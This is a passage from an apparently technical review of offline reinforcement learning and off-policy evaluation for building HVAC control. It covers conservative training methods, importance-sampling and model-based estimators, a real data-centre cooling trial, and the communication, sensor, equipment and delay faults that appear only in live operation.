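In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "objective mismatch" for training a model to predict the next step when the goal is good control. In their experiments, one-step prediction scores did not always correlate with control performance. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the mismatch as often acceptable when the task stays the same and the model fits data from the current policy. A log from an incumbent controller does not meet the second condition, because a different policy produced the data.

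The evidence from buildings is mixed. *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (Raisch, Germann and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Stoffel and colleagues in a real building, where a neural network predicted best but a linear model controlled best. The linear model needed daily updates, which may have contributed to its success. *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024) reports a field study in which the controller saved energy over 24 days with a model that missed the peaks in electricity use. After the researchers retuned the model by hand, it captured the peaks much better, but its typical error rose from 1.2 to 1.4 kW because the earlier model had kept its error low by staying close to the average.

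In other results, lower prediction error accompanied better control. Raisch and colleagues cite work by Blum and colleagues in which one model had twice the prediction error of another and the cost of MPC differed by 20 per cent. In their own tests on eight simulated buildings, the method that predicted best among those using a simple physical model also gave the lowest control costs, on average 12.9 per cent below those of a standard fitting method. There is therefore good reason to distrust a model with a large prediction error, but a small difference in error is weak evidence that one controller will perform better than another.

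### How offline RL limits the damage

Researchers in offline RL, which learns a policy from a fixed log, have designed methods to deal with these problems. Most of the methods use a value estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the predicted total future reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy *π*. For each row of the log, training moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

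where *r* is the recorded reward, *s′* is the next recorded state and *γ* is the discount factor. The action *π*(*s′*) comes from the new policy, so it may be one that the incumbent never took in that state. The network then has to extrapolate, and the repeated updates carry any error back to earlier states. The policy makes this worse because training steers it towards actions with high estimates. The hotel controller's value estimate of −34,000 was an extreme case of extrapolation.

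One remedy keeps the policy near the logged behaviour. A method called TD3+BC chooses the policy that maximises, on average over the log,

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2$$

The second term penalises the squared distance from the logged action *a*. Suppose the logged valve position is 12 per cent and the value estimate rises by *g* for each percentage point that the valve closes. The best command is then 12 − *λg*/2, so the policy departs from the log in proportion to the predicted benefit. If that benefit is false, the policy still moves in the wrong direction, though not as far as it would without the penalty. The method also divides *λ* by the average size of *Q*, which keeps very large value estimates from outweighing the penalty.

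Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead lowers the value of unfamiliar actions. Its value estimate minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r+\gamma\hat{Q}(s',\pi(s'))-Q(s,a)\right)^2\right] + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}[Q(s,\pi(s))]-\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

where the averages run over the log and *Q̂* is the estimate from the previous round. The first part fits the recorded rewards. The second, weighted by *α*, pushes down the values of the new policy's actions and pushes up those of the logged ones. For an action that is common in the log, the recorded rewards resist the push. For an action the log lacks, little does, so its value falls and the policy avoids it. A useful but untried command receives the same treatment as a dangerous one.

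Designers can also build physics into the method. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train one network *f* to predict how the state will change and another, *g*, to predict the change in reverse. Since the two should cancel, they penalise

$$\ell(s,a) = \left\| f(s,a) + g\left(s+f(s,a),\,a\right)\right\|^2$$

In their system, *s* and *a* are compressed versions of the state and action. If *f* predicts that a room will cool by 0.2 °C and *g* predicts a reverse change of only 0.1 °C, the predictions are inconsistent, and the penalty discourages the policy from relying on them. The check tests only consistency, so the rival room model can pass it perfectly, because *x*(next) = 0.5*x* + 0.3 can be reversed exactly.

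### A comparison in simulation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, compared several of these methods in simulations of a mixed residential and office building and a two-zone data centre. They made two logs of three million steps each. The first came from an RL controller that was still learning and tried a wide range of actions. The second came from a fully trained controller with random noise added at 10 per cent of steps. Ordinary RL methods and offline methods both did well on the first log. On the second, which was less varied, the ordinary methods did much worse, while the offline methods, including TD3+BC and CQL, still did well. CQL tended to do best.

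The logs were more useful than those from most real buildings because even the narrow one contained random variation. Wang and colleagues found that CQL learned better with a moderate amount of noise in the log than with almost none. In those experiments, they also used the simulator to test the controller at every stage of training and reported the best result, which no one can do with an occupied building.

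Wang and colleagues' abstract reports a reduction of up to 28.5 per cent in temperature violations and power savings of up to 12.1 per cent, but these figures come from different buildings. In the data centre, violations fell from 30.9 to 2.36 per cent of the time, while power use rose by about 5 per cent. In the mixed-use building, violations fell from 35 to 28 per cent of the time and power use fell by 12.1 per cent. Both results are for controllers trained by interacting with the simulator, although Wang and colleagues say that CQL controllers trained on those controllers' data performed similarly.

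### Two thousand hours in a data centre

Zhan and colleagues provide much stronger evidence, because their offline-trained controller ran real equipment. They tested it from January to December 2024 in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The rooms had 11 and 10 air-cooling units, which work like the hotel's fan-coil units. Every five minutes, the controller directly set each unit's fan speed and valve opening. The existing system used proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, which add to PI control a term for how fast the error is changing.

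The team used no simulator and trained on 20 months of logs from Room A and 15 months from Room B. The logs covered a narrow range of operating conditions because staff had rarely changed the PID setpoints. But they included the servers' power use, the main source of heat, which removes one important source of confounding. The equivalent for the room in the worked example would be a record of sunlight.

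The reward was

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1\sum f^3 - \beta_2\sum \ln\left(1+e^{T_c-\rho_T}\right) - \beta_3\sum o - \beta_4\sum \ln\left(1+e^{T_l-\rho_L}\right)$$

where *f* is a unit's fan speed, *o* its valve opening, *T_c* a temperature in a cold aisle, from which the servers draw their air, and *T_l* the temperature of the air leaving a unit. The constants *ρ* are temperature limits and the *β*s are weights. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a fan running 10 per cent slower uses about 27 per cent less. The logarithmic penalties are close to zero well below a limit and rise by about one unit per degree well above it. They never become infinite, so a large enough energy saving could outweigh a violation.

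To train the policy, Zhan and colleagues combined the two safeguards described above, maximising

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2 - \ell(s,\pi(s))$$

In operation, they averaged each command with the previous four outputs. If the policy suddenly raised a fan from 40 to 90 per cent and held it there, the fan would speed up in five steps of ten points and reach the new speed 20 minutes after the first step. This smooths the control but delays an urgent response. They describe no fixed safety limits on commands and acknowledge that reward penalties may not ensure safety in some special conditions. The main protection in the early stages came from the data centre's operator, who let the controller run only four units at first, then six, with PID control running the rest, and finally all of them.

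The table gives the energy used by the cooling units as a percentage of the energy used by the servers.

| Units under learned control | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| None (PID, May) | 4.32–4.42 | 6.03–6.04 |
| Four (May) | 3.62–3.68 | 5.16–5.19 |
| Six (September) | 3.63 | 5.06 |
| All (October–November) | 3.40 | 4.85 |

Zhan and colleagues report these reductions as savings of 14 to 21 per cent, with no violation of the 25 °C cold-aisle limit in more than 2,000 hours of operation.

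The percentages cover only the cooling units in the server rooms, not the chillers and pumps that supply their cold water. When the learned controller ran all of Room A's cooling units, they drew 19.7 kW, about 4 to 5 kW less than under PID control, while the room's servers drew 578 kW. The learned controller tended to slow the fans and open the valves a little further, which could shift some of the work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues checked for this and found that pump speed and incoming water temperature stayed steady when the controller took over, but they do not report the chillers' energy use.

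The comparison for full control is also weak because it compares autumn runs with two periods of several hours in May. In a better comparison, four units in Room B ran under the learned controller for two weeks and under PID control for the next two. The learned controller used less energy at every level of server load, and both controllers kept the cold aisles below 25 °C. In each room, tests also showed lower energy use just after a takeover than just before it.

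The full-control runs in the table lasted 24 hours in Room A and about 55 hours in Room B. During many of the other hours, PID-controlled units were still cooling the same room and could have compensated for the learned controller's mistakes. Even if all 2,000 hours counted equally and violations occurred at random, observing zero violations would be statistically compatible with a rate of about 13 a year.

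Zhan and colleagues compared their method with others on a small test rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit, under a stricter cold-aisle limit of 22 °C. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads. CQL, the best method in Wang and colleagues' simulations, saved energy but did poorly at keeping the cold aisle within the limit. Zhan and colleagues' method had no violations. The runs were short and the team was testing its own method, but the result suggests that a ranking from simulation may not hold on real equipment. Removing the time-reversal penalty made the controller less efficient on the same rig. The penalty had also lowered the model's prediction error on Room B's data, so in this case better prediction and better control went together.

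The trial shows that a controller trained only on a narrow log can run real equipment well. This does not refute the argument about prediction error, because the team relied on much more than a low error. They restrained the policy during training, smoothed its commands and let it take over the units in stages. They chose which models to deploy by using offline policy evaluation and inspecting the commands each model proposed. They do not report the offline scores alongside the live results, so it is unclear whether those scores ranked the candidates correctly.

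## Estimating an untried controller's performance from a log

The data-centre team chose which controllers to install partly by off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one policy would perform from data recorded under another. The quantity of interest is the policy's value, the total reward it would earn on average:

$$v(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}r_t\right]$$

Here *r_t* is the reward at step *t*, *γ* is the discount factor and *H* is the number of steps, for example the 288 five-minute steps of a day. If the new policy had run the building, an analyst could average the recorded rewards, but the log holds only rewards from the incumbent's operation.

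The estimate requires coverage, meaning that the incumbent had some chance of taking every action the new policy would take in the same situation. A policy that closes the cooling valve in hot rooms lacks coverage if the incumbent never did so. The log must also contain the variables that drove the incumbent's choices. Otherwise, confounding will bias the result, as the unrecorded sunshine did in the cooled room.

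*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) adds the easier requirement that the analyst split the log and evaluate a policy on data that were not used to learn it.

### Reweighting the log

Importance sampling gives more weight to the logged runs that the new policy would have produced more often. With *π*₀ as the incumbent, *π*₁ as the new policy and *n* logged runs, the estimate is

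$$\hat v_{IS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}r_t^{(i)},\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_1(a_t^{(i)}\mid s_t^{(i)})}{\pi_0(a_t^{(i)}\mid s_t^{(i)})}$$

For example, the incumbent might run a ventilation fan at normal speed with probability 0.9 and boost it with probability 0.1, while the new policy would use 0.8 and 0.2. A normal step then has a weight of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and a boosted step has a weight of 0.2/0.1, or 2. If a normal step costs 5 cents and a boosted one 10 cents, the log shows an average of 5.5 cents per step. The weighted average is 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) × 5 + 0.1 × 2 × 10, or 6 cents, which equals the new policy's expected cost per step.

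Importance sampling needs no model of the building, and its estimate is right on average. Its main source of error is variance, because a few heavily weighted runs can dominate the result. Analysts measure the lost precision by the effective sample size, which *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) interprets as the number of samples drawn directly from the target distribution that would give the same variance. When the weights average one, a common approximation divides the number of logged runs by the mean of the squared weights.

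For one fan decision, the mean squared weight is 0.9 × (0.8/0.9)² + 0.1 × 2², or 1.11. The incumbent makes each choice independently, so the mean squared weight over n steps is 1.11ⁿ.

| Length of each run | Mean squared weight | Effective size of 1,000 logged runs |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 1.11 | 900 |
| 12 steps (an hour) | 3.5 | about 280 |
| 288 steps (a day) | about 1.5 × 10¹³ | about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

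By this measure, the analyst would need about 41 billion years of logs to match a single day under the new policy, although the two policies differ only modestly at each step. The incumbent boosts the fan about 29 times a day, and the new policy would do so about 58 times. A logged day with 29 boosts has a weight of about 0.00003. A day with 58 boosts has a weight of about 500,000, but the incumbent reaches 58 or more only about once in five million days. A log of 1,000 days will almost certainly contain no such day, so the estimated cost will usually be far too low.

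Analysts often estimate the effective sample size from the weights in the log by dividing the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) notes that this estimate always lies between one and the number of samples and can differ substantially from the true value. In the fan example, the estimate would never fall below one day, although the true value is far smaller.

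Two variants reduce the variance. Step-wise importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, so the first hour's rewards are unaffected by later ratios, but evening rewards are still multiplied by most of the day's ratios. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*, which introduces some bias but keeps the estimate within the range of the logged results. If one unusual day has nearly all the weight, though, the estimate will be close to that day's result.

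A larger improvement comes from assuming that each command affects the building only briefly. In the earlier cooled room, nine-tenths of any excess carries over to the next step, so after three hours, or 36 steps, about 98 per cent of the effect of one command has gone. An analyst could therefore weight each reward using only the last 36 decisions, which lowers the mean squared weight from 15 trillion to about 44 but introduces a small bias. More generally, *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) shows that a single long run can be enough to evaluate a policy quite different from the incumbent, provided that the system's behaviour stays the same over time and the recorded state captures everything relevant. When the behaviour changes over time, analysts can evaluate only policies close to the incumbent.

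Buildings meet those assumptions only roughly. Luo and colleagues found that chillers lose capacity over months as dirt and scale build up, then recover at once when staff clean them, while temperature sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. Incumbent controllers with memory, such as a PI loop or a compressor timer, can make estimates even less reliable. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) constructs pairs of systems that an analyst can tell apart only when a rare observation appears. If each run contains that observation with probability *p*, the best guess after *n* runs is wrong with probability ½(1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a million, the best guess after 1,000 runs is still wrong almost half the time.

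### Model-based and fitted estimates

Model-based estimation fits a model *f̂* of the building to the log and runs the new policy in it, starting from recorded situations:

$$\hat v_{M}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\,\hat r\left(\hat s_t^{(i)},\pi_1(\hat s_t^{(i)})\right),\qquad \hat s_{t+1}=\hat f\left(\hat s_t,\pi_1(\hat s_t)\right)$$

The model-based estimate varies little from one log to another, but any error in the model biases it. Suppose the analyst scores discomfort as the square of the temperature error and uses the rival room model in which the valve has no effect. For a policy that keeps the valve closed, the discomfort score settles at 0.6², or 0.36 per step, in the model but at 3.0², or 9, in the real room. Jiang and Li consider such estimates less credible than weighted ones because analysts can rarely measure this bias from the data.

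Fitted Q evaluation, which *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) introduced, estimates the new policy's future reward without simulating the building. It starts from *Q*₀ = 0 and repeatedly solves a regression problem over the rows of the log:

$$Q_k=\arg\min_{g}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\left(g(s,a)-\left[r+\gamma\,Q_{k-1}(s',\pi_1(s'))\right]\right)^2$$

The final estimate is the average of *Q*(*s*, *π*₁(*s*)) over the starting situations. If a policy closes the valve at two o'clock, the first pass accounts only for that step's reward, including the energy saved. The second pass adds the effect of the slightly warmer room five minutes later, and discomfort at five o'clock enters only after about 36 passes. As in offline RL, the main source of error is extrapolation. If the log has no examples of a warm room with a closed valve, the regression has to extrapolate the value of that combination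 from other data.

Unlike offline RL, fitted Q evaluation keeps the policy fixed, so training does not steer it towards overestimated actions. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates can still favour those whose performance is overestimated, as it did with the twenty heating plans.

Fitted Q evaluation also has its own settings. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026), which uses it as a comparison, chose one of 24 versions for each of six test problems, using four different versions in total.

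### Correcting a model with weights

Doubly robust estimation starts from a value estimate and uses the weighted log to correct it. Jiang and Li compute it backwards from the end of each run:

$$V_t=\hat V(s_t)+\frac{\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}\left(r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right),\qquad V_{H+1}=0$$

*Q̂* is the value estimate for each action, *V̂* is its average over the new policy's actions, and the final estimate is the average of *V*₁ over all runs. For a single fan decision, suppose the model predicts that a boosted step costs 8 cents when it actually costs 10. The model alone would put the new policy's cost at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6 cents. In the log, each boosted step costs 2 cents more than predicted and has a weight of 2. One step in ten is boosted, so the average correction is 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4 cents, which brings the estimate to the correct 6 cents.

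The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, its estimate is right if either the action probabilities or the value model is right. Its main source of error is still variance. Jiang and Li prove that a good value model removes the variance due to the incumbent's random choices, but the variance from random weather and visitors remains, and the weights amplify it. Over 288 steps, the estimate may therefore be very uncertain even with a perfect value model.

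Combining methods does not always help in practice. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators in eight simulated tasks, which included driving games and small grid worlds but no buildings. No estimator was best overall. The most successful, a hybrid built on fitted Q evaluation, came within 10 per cent of the best result in 30 per cent of conditions. Plain fitted Q evaluation did so in 23.7 per cent, and it was the best of the model and regression methods when data were scarce. The best pure weighting method did so in 4.7 per cent. Long runs and large differences between the policies made every kind of estimator less accurate.

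### An incumbent that never varies

In the fan example, the incumbent chose at random, but most building controllers always give the same command in the same situation. In the cooled room, the incumbent sets the valve to 12 per cent whenever the temperature is 0.6 °C above the setpoint. If a new policy would choose 15 per cent there, the weight for that action is 1 divided by 0, which is undefined.

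Software may not report an error, because the log has no rows with the valve at 15 per cent. Every row has it at 12 per cent, which the new policy would never choose, so each row's weight is 0 divided by 1, or zero. Ordinary importance sampling therefore estimates zero for any policy that never chooses the logged setting, however good or bad the policy is. Weighted importance sampling gives zero divided by zero. In doubly robust estimation, the correction is zero, which leaves the model's estimate with its errors uncorrected.

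One workaround is to treat a deterministic policy as slightly random. *Hopes*, Foobot's software library for off-policy evaluation, gives every action a small probability to avoid dividing by zero. According to its documentation, which uses HVAC control as an example, this biases the estimate and may increase its variance. The workaround also doesn't supply the rows missing from the log.

Analysts can instead soften the new policy by giving it a small chance of taking some other action at each step. In medical research, Tang and Wiens (2021) set this chance at 1 per cent in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated patient records lasted at most 20 steps, so the softened policy had at least an 82 per cent probability of matching the unsoftened one at every step. Over a building's 288-step day, that probability would fall to 6 per cent.

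More specialised methods relax only some of the requirements. *Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies* (2024) handles a deterministic new policy with continuous actions, such as valve positions, but assumes that the incumbent acted at random. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2022) allows some deterministic incumbents and proves that its estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate. That result covers single decisions, such as who should get a coupon, whereas a heating command affects a room for hours.

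Luo and colleagues met this problem in their chiller plants. The incumbent controller was fully deterministic, and many of its commands never changed in the records, which covered less than a year. The neural networks often made no use of the commands and still scored well, because the state alone was enough to predict the outcome. The team had no accurate simulator, so it wrote tests of the models' responses. In one test, the team took a moment when the chillers' water setpoint was 42 °F (5.6 °C), moved the setpoint half a degree Fahrenheit up and down, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change that engineers expected. Such a test can expose a model that makes no use of the commands, but it depends on the engineers' expectations being right.

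Real randomisation meets the coverage condition if the operator records the probabilities. Frequent random choices would produce huge weights, as in the fan example, so it helps to make few of them. If the incumbent chose between two modes every six hours, with the fan example's probabilities, a day would contain four random choices and the mean squared weight would be only 1.5. The new policy would also have to choose only every six hours, which suits setpoints better than valves.

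### A test for building control

In *Towards Off-policy Evaluation as a Prerequisite for Real-world Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2020) examined which estimators suit building records. They ruled out importance sampling and the hybrid methods by argument, because both need an incumbent controller that sometimes departs from its usual actions. They tested only the model-based method, and only in simulation.

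The test used a detailed physics model of a 600 m² space at Carnegie Mellon University. A proportional controller, which the researchers had matched to data from the real system, heated the space by adjusting the temperature of the supply water. Simulated operation from January to March, with typical weather, produced the log. The cost at each 15-minute step was

$$C=\eta\,(x-x_{sp})^2+u$$

where *x* is the room temperature, *x_sp* its setpoint and *u* the supply-water temperature, which stands in for energy use. The comfort weight *η* was 3 when people were present and 0.1 when they were not.

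The ten candidate policies were successive versions of one neural network trained to copy the incumbent controller. The network's copying error fell as training went on, but its control costs did not fall steadily. The version from the 20th training round had the lowest energy cost and the version from the 30th had the lowest comfort cost, so the researchers could not use copying error to choose which version to install.

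To estimate these costs from the log, the team fitted a linear model that predicted the next room temperature from the previous three hours of temperatures, the water temperature, and disturbances such as the weather. Its typical error was 0.14 °C on weather from another year. The team ran each policy in this model, then in the full physics model to obtain the true cost. On average, the estimates were off by 1.84 per cent for energy and 14.1 per cent for comfort. They were consistently too high, like those of the earlier planning model that overstated every plan by €5, so the order of the policies barely changed and a designer using the estimates would have picked the right policy.

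The ranking is encouraging, but the test was easy. Every candidate imitated the incumbent, and the one that Chen and colleagues plot behaved much like it, so the linear model seldom had to predict the effect of unfamiliar commands. A policy that saved energy by heating in a new pattern would have been harder to evaluate. The ranking was also checked against a simulator without faulty sensors or stuck valves. Without published scores from the data-centre trial, it remains unclear how accurate such rankings are on real equipment.

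The uncertainty estimates were less reliable than the ranking. Chen and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of the log, refitted the model to each and took the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the estimates. For the policy they describe in detail, the true energy cost lay inside this range but the true comfort cost lay outside it. Resampling also failed to correct the bias, and they point out that it cannot reveal errors caused by the form of the model or by situations missing from the log. In the noise-free room, for example, an analyst who fits the rival model gets the same wrong temperature from every resample, and therefore a narrow interval around it.

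### Screening, coverage checks and intervals

An estimate can be too inaccurate to certify a controller and still be useful for rejecting poor ones. Tang and Wiens scored 96 candidate policies for treating sepsis in a simulator and compared the scores with the true values. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering, was 0.89 for fitted Q evaluation, 0.74 for weighted importance sampling, 0.66 for the model-based method and 0.64 for a doubly robust hybrid. The top-scoring policy was not always the best, but the top five nearly always included one whose true value was close to the best. They also used weighted importance sampling, which takes little computation, to cut the field to 24 and then ranked those with fitted Q evaluation. This worked at least as well as applying fitted Q evaluation to all 96.

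Those figures come from logs that suit the methods unusually well, with 10,000 patient records and a treatment policy that picked among eight actions at random. A building log would give a less reliable ranking. Even so, wrongly rejecting a good policy loses some energy savings, which is less serious than wrongly approving a bad one that may leave people cold.

An analyst can also use the coverage condition as a separate test, by checking how often the incumbent gave a command similar to each one the candidate proposes in a similar situation. For the hotel project's lookup model, the distance to the seven matching moments would have been more informative than the prediction based on them. If the log covers a candidate's commands well except when it closes valves on hot afternoons, engineers can prohibit that action or test it under supervision.

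Where the log does support an estimate, an interval shows how firmly. Jiang and Li give a strict version: with probability 1 − *δ*, the average of *n* independent results whose range is *b* lies within

$$b\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

of the true value. Take 1,000 logged hours of the two-speed fan and scale each hour's total reward to lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible weight for an hour is 2¹², or 4,096, so the strict 95 per cent interval is about ±176, which is useless for a number between 0 and 1. The usual normal approximation gives at most about ±0.12. It is much narrower because it relies on the weights that occurred in the sample, and it can mislead when the important ones are too rare to appear.

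For a deterministic incumbent, the interval has to come from the range of models that fit the log. In the cooled room, an engineer might believe that between 80 and 92 per cent of any temperature error carries over with the valve closed. The models that fit both the log and this belief predict that the room would settle between 1.5 and 3.75 °C above its setpoint. If the limit is 2.8 °C, the engineer cannot tell from the log whether closing the valve is acceptable.

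## Faults that appear only in live operation

Log replay and off-policy evaluation assume an intact control loop, in which every command reaches the equipment on time, the sensors are accurate, and nobody else changes the controls. Any of these assumptions can fail in a live building. The resulting faults are easiest to classify by their source: the link between the controller and the actuator, the sensors, the equipment, the timing, people's actions, or a lower-level control loop between the learned controller and the machine.

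Replay misses most of them because its recorded readings do not respond to the new controller's commands.

### Lost and overridden commands

A learned controller often runs on a separate computer and sends its commands through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another. *Long-term experimental evaluation and comparison of advanced controls for HVAC systems* (2024) compared three controllers in a real building testbed over more than five months. Most of the control failures came from API communication, which a simulated comparison of the same algorithms would normally leave out. All three controllers kept indoor conditions acceptable and used less energy than the baseline. Hierarchical data-driven predictive control, which plans at both room and system level with models fitted to data, saved more than 50 per cent. Reinforcement learning saved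 48 per cent, and differentiable predictive control, which trains its policy in advance, saved 30.6 per cent.

Home networks have similar problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes an RL controller for an occupied house in Madrid, where a heat pump supplies warm water to underfloor heating in thirteen zones. After training in simulation, the controller ran the heating from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Every 30 minutes it set the water temperature and opened or closed the valves through relays on the house's Wi-Fi. Installers usually put valve controls in a recessed metal box, which weakens the signal. When a relay lost its connection, a valve could stay in its old position until the next decision.

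The cooled room from the earlier sections shows how a lost connection can increase the temperature error. Suppose the incumbent has the valve 12 per cent open and the room has settled 0.6 °C above its setpoint. Sunshine then raises the heat gain from 0.3 to 0.5 °C per step. With the loop working, the error would rise to 1.0 °C. If the connection is lost and the valve stays at 12 per cent, the error reaches 2.0 °C after an hour and eventually 2.6 °C. The Madrid trial was a weak test of this fault because the spring sun often warmed rooms to their upper comfort limit with the heating valves closed, so a valve that failed to open would have done little harm.

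A command can also arrive and have no effect because other software changes or ignores it, as the BMS could do in the chiller trials. Status displays may not show this. While testing their hotel system, Ali and colleagues found that 78 of 104 units reported the learned controller as active although the software was issuing no commands for them. Had this happened in a live trial, the incumbent's results on three-quarters of the units would have been recorded as the learned controller's.

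The basic check is to read the setpoint or valve position back after each command. A read-back shows only that the command arrived, so engineers should also look for a physical effect, such as colder air leaving the coil. They can test the response to an outage by causing one. In *Lessons learned from the development and implementation of a workforce training curriculum*, Casillas, Ham and colleagues describe engineering students who ran MPC in a research house at the University of California, Davis, and staged failures to work out how to handle them. Many smaller commercial buildings have too little equipment for such checks. *Deploying advanced supervisory control strategies to small- and medium-sized commercial buildings* lists missing control and communication infrastructure as one of the two main obstacles to such control in these buildings.

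### Sensors that are wrong, missing or unfamiliar

If the temperature sensor in the cooled room drifts until it reads 0.5 °C too low, the incumbent controller opens the valve less, and the room settles 1.0 °C above its setpoint instead of 0.6 °C. The log shows an error of only 0.5 °C, so control appears to have improved. Replay uses the same readings as the controller's input and to measure its success, so it cannot reveal the drift, although a second thermometer can.

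Brief sensor errors are easier to see in a log, but replay understates the harm they do. In the hotel records that Ali and colleagues replayed through their forecasting program, three single-reading spikes of 3.3 to 5.1 °C disturbed the forecasts for at most nine cycles, or 45 minutes, but a controller would have acted on them. In the cooled room, a reading 5.1 °C too high would make the incumbent's rule open the valve fully for one step and cool the room by an extra 1.8 °C. In replay the same spike produces the same command, but the next recorded temperature doesn't show the extra cooling. Range checks catch impossible readings, and fixed limits on how fast a command may change reduce the damage from wrong readings that look plausible.

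A controller may be trained on inputs that are available only in the simulator. The Madrid controller used readings of diffuse sunlight and of a water temperature at the heat pump that the house's sensors could not provide, so the team had to retrain it without them. Outdoor humidity and solar radiation at the house also differed substantially from the weather file used in the simulation, and the team adjusted the simulated weather to match. Manjavacas and colleagues report that the final policy ran in the house without further fine-tuning, but the trial is weaker evidence of direct transfer than it first appears because they had already used measurements from the house to correct the simulation.

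The Davis students had other problems with live data: gaps when the wireless controller lost contact with its cloud service, noisy readings and inconsistent timestamps. Engineers can find most of these problems by comparing each input in the live feed with the training data before the controller takes control. They should compare each reading's usual range, how often it is missing and how old it is when it arrives.

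### Changed or broken equipment

*Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually long series of trials in a large office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Between 2020 and 2025, the researchers' MPC ran the cooling and ventilation of two floors for 104 days in total. It re-estimated its model of the rooms and fans from data every day, but they had calibrated the model of the cooling equipment only once.

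By the spring of 2025, compressor alarms had left one of the four rooftop units with no mechanical cooling and another with half its capacity. The control signals to the failed compressors stayed at 100 per cent while the compressors' measured speed was zero. Comparing the signals with the measured speed would have revealed the fault, but reading back the signals alone would not have.

Once the engineers knew about the faults, they updated the MPC's model to limit the two units to 0 and 50 per cent of their cooling capacity. The MPC then drew in cold outdoor air throughout the following night. Midday discomfort was lower than on the previous day, although some zones became too cold. Two warm days are too few to estimate the usual benefit, but they show that the same planning method can produce a very different plan once its model includes the faults. The building's rule-based controls had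 no equivalent adjustment, and they let zones overheat for parts of the day during those tests.

A partial fault can be harder to notice because feedback compensates for it. If dirt halves the effect of the cooling valve, the room under the incumbent follows

$$x_{next} = 0.9x - 0.01(20x) + 0.3 = 0.7x + 0.3$$

A system with a dirty coil settles at 1.0 °C with the valve 20 per cent open. A healthy coil gives the same readings on a sunny afternoon, so an analyst who has only temperatures and valve positions cannot tell the two cases apart. An engineer can distinguish them by opening the valve another ten percentage points and holding it there for three steps. A healthy coil then lowers the temperature by 0.54 °C, and a dirty one lowers it by 0.27 °C.

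Replaying a log recorded before a fault developed tests the new controller on the building as it was without the fault. A more recent log may show the fault, but only under the existing controller's commands.

### Delays

A delayed controller keeps reacting to an error that its earlier commands are about to correct. Consider a learned controller for the cooled room that opens the valve by 40 per cent per degree of error, twice as much as the incumbent. If its commands take effect at once, the error follows

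$$x_{next} = 0.9x - 0.02(40x) + 0.3 = 0.1x + 0.3$$

In a simulator without delay, the new controller looks clearly better than the existing one. The room settles 0.33 °C above its setpoint, compared with 0.6 °C under the existing controller, and the new controller removes nine-tenths of any disturbance in a single step.

Now let each command take effect two steps, or ten minutes, late. The valve's effect at step *k* depends on the temperature two steps earlier:

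$$x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k - 0.8x_{k-2} + 0.3$$

The settled value is still 0.33 °C, but the room may no longer reach it. To find out, write the deviation from that value at step *k* as *z* to the power *k*, which gives

$$z^3 = 0.9z^2 - 0.8$$

The largest solutions are a pair of complex numbers of magnitude 1.065. The temperature swings up and down because the solutions are complex, and the swings grow by about 6 per cent per step because the magnitude is above 1. Each full swing takes about 44 minutes and is about 1.7 times as large as the one before.

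The same calculation for other cases gives the size of a disturbance after each step, as a percentage of its size one step earlier:

| Delay | Incumbent (*u* = 20*x*) | New controller (*u* = 40*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| One step | 63% | 89% |
| Two steps | 87% | 106% |

Starting from a disturbance of only 0.1 °C, the swings grow for about two hours, until the valve is completely closed and can close no further. The room temperature then swings between about 0.3 °C below its setpoint and 0.8 °C above it, while the valve moves from closed to about a third open and back some thirty times a day. Occupants might hardly notice, and the swings would stay within a one-degree comfort limit, but the valve would wear out early.

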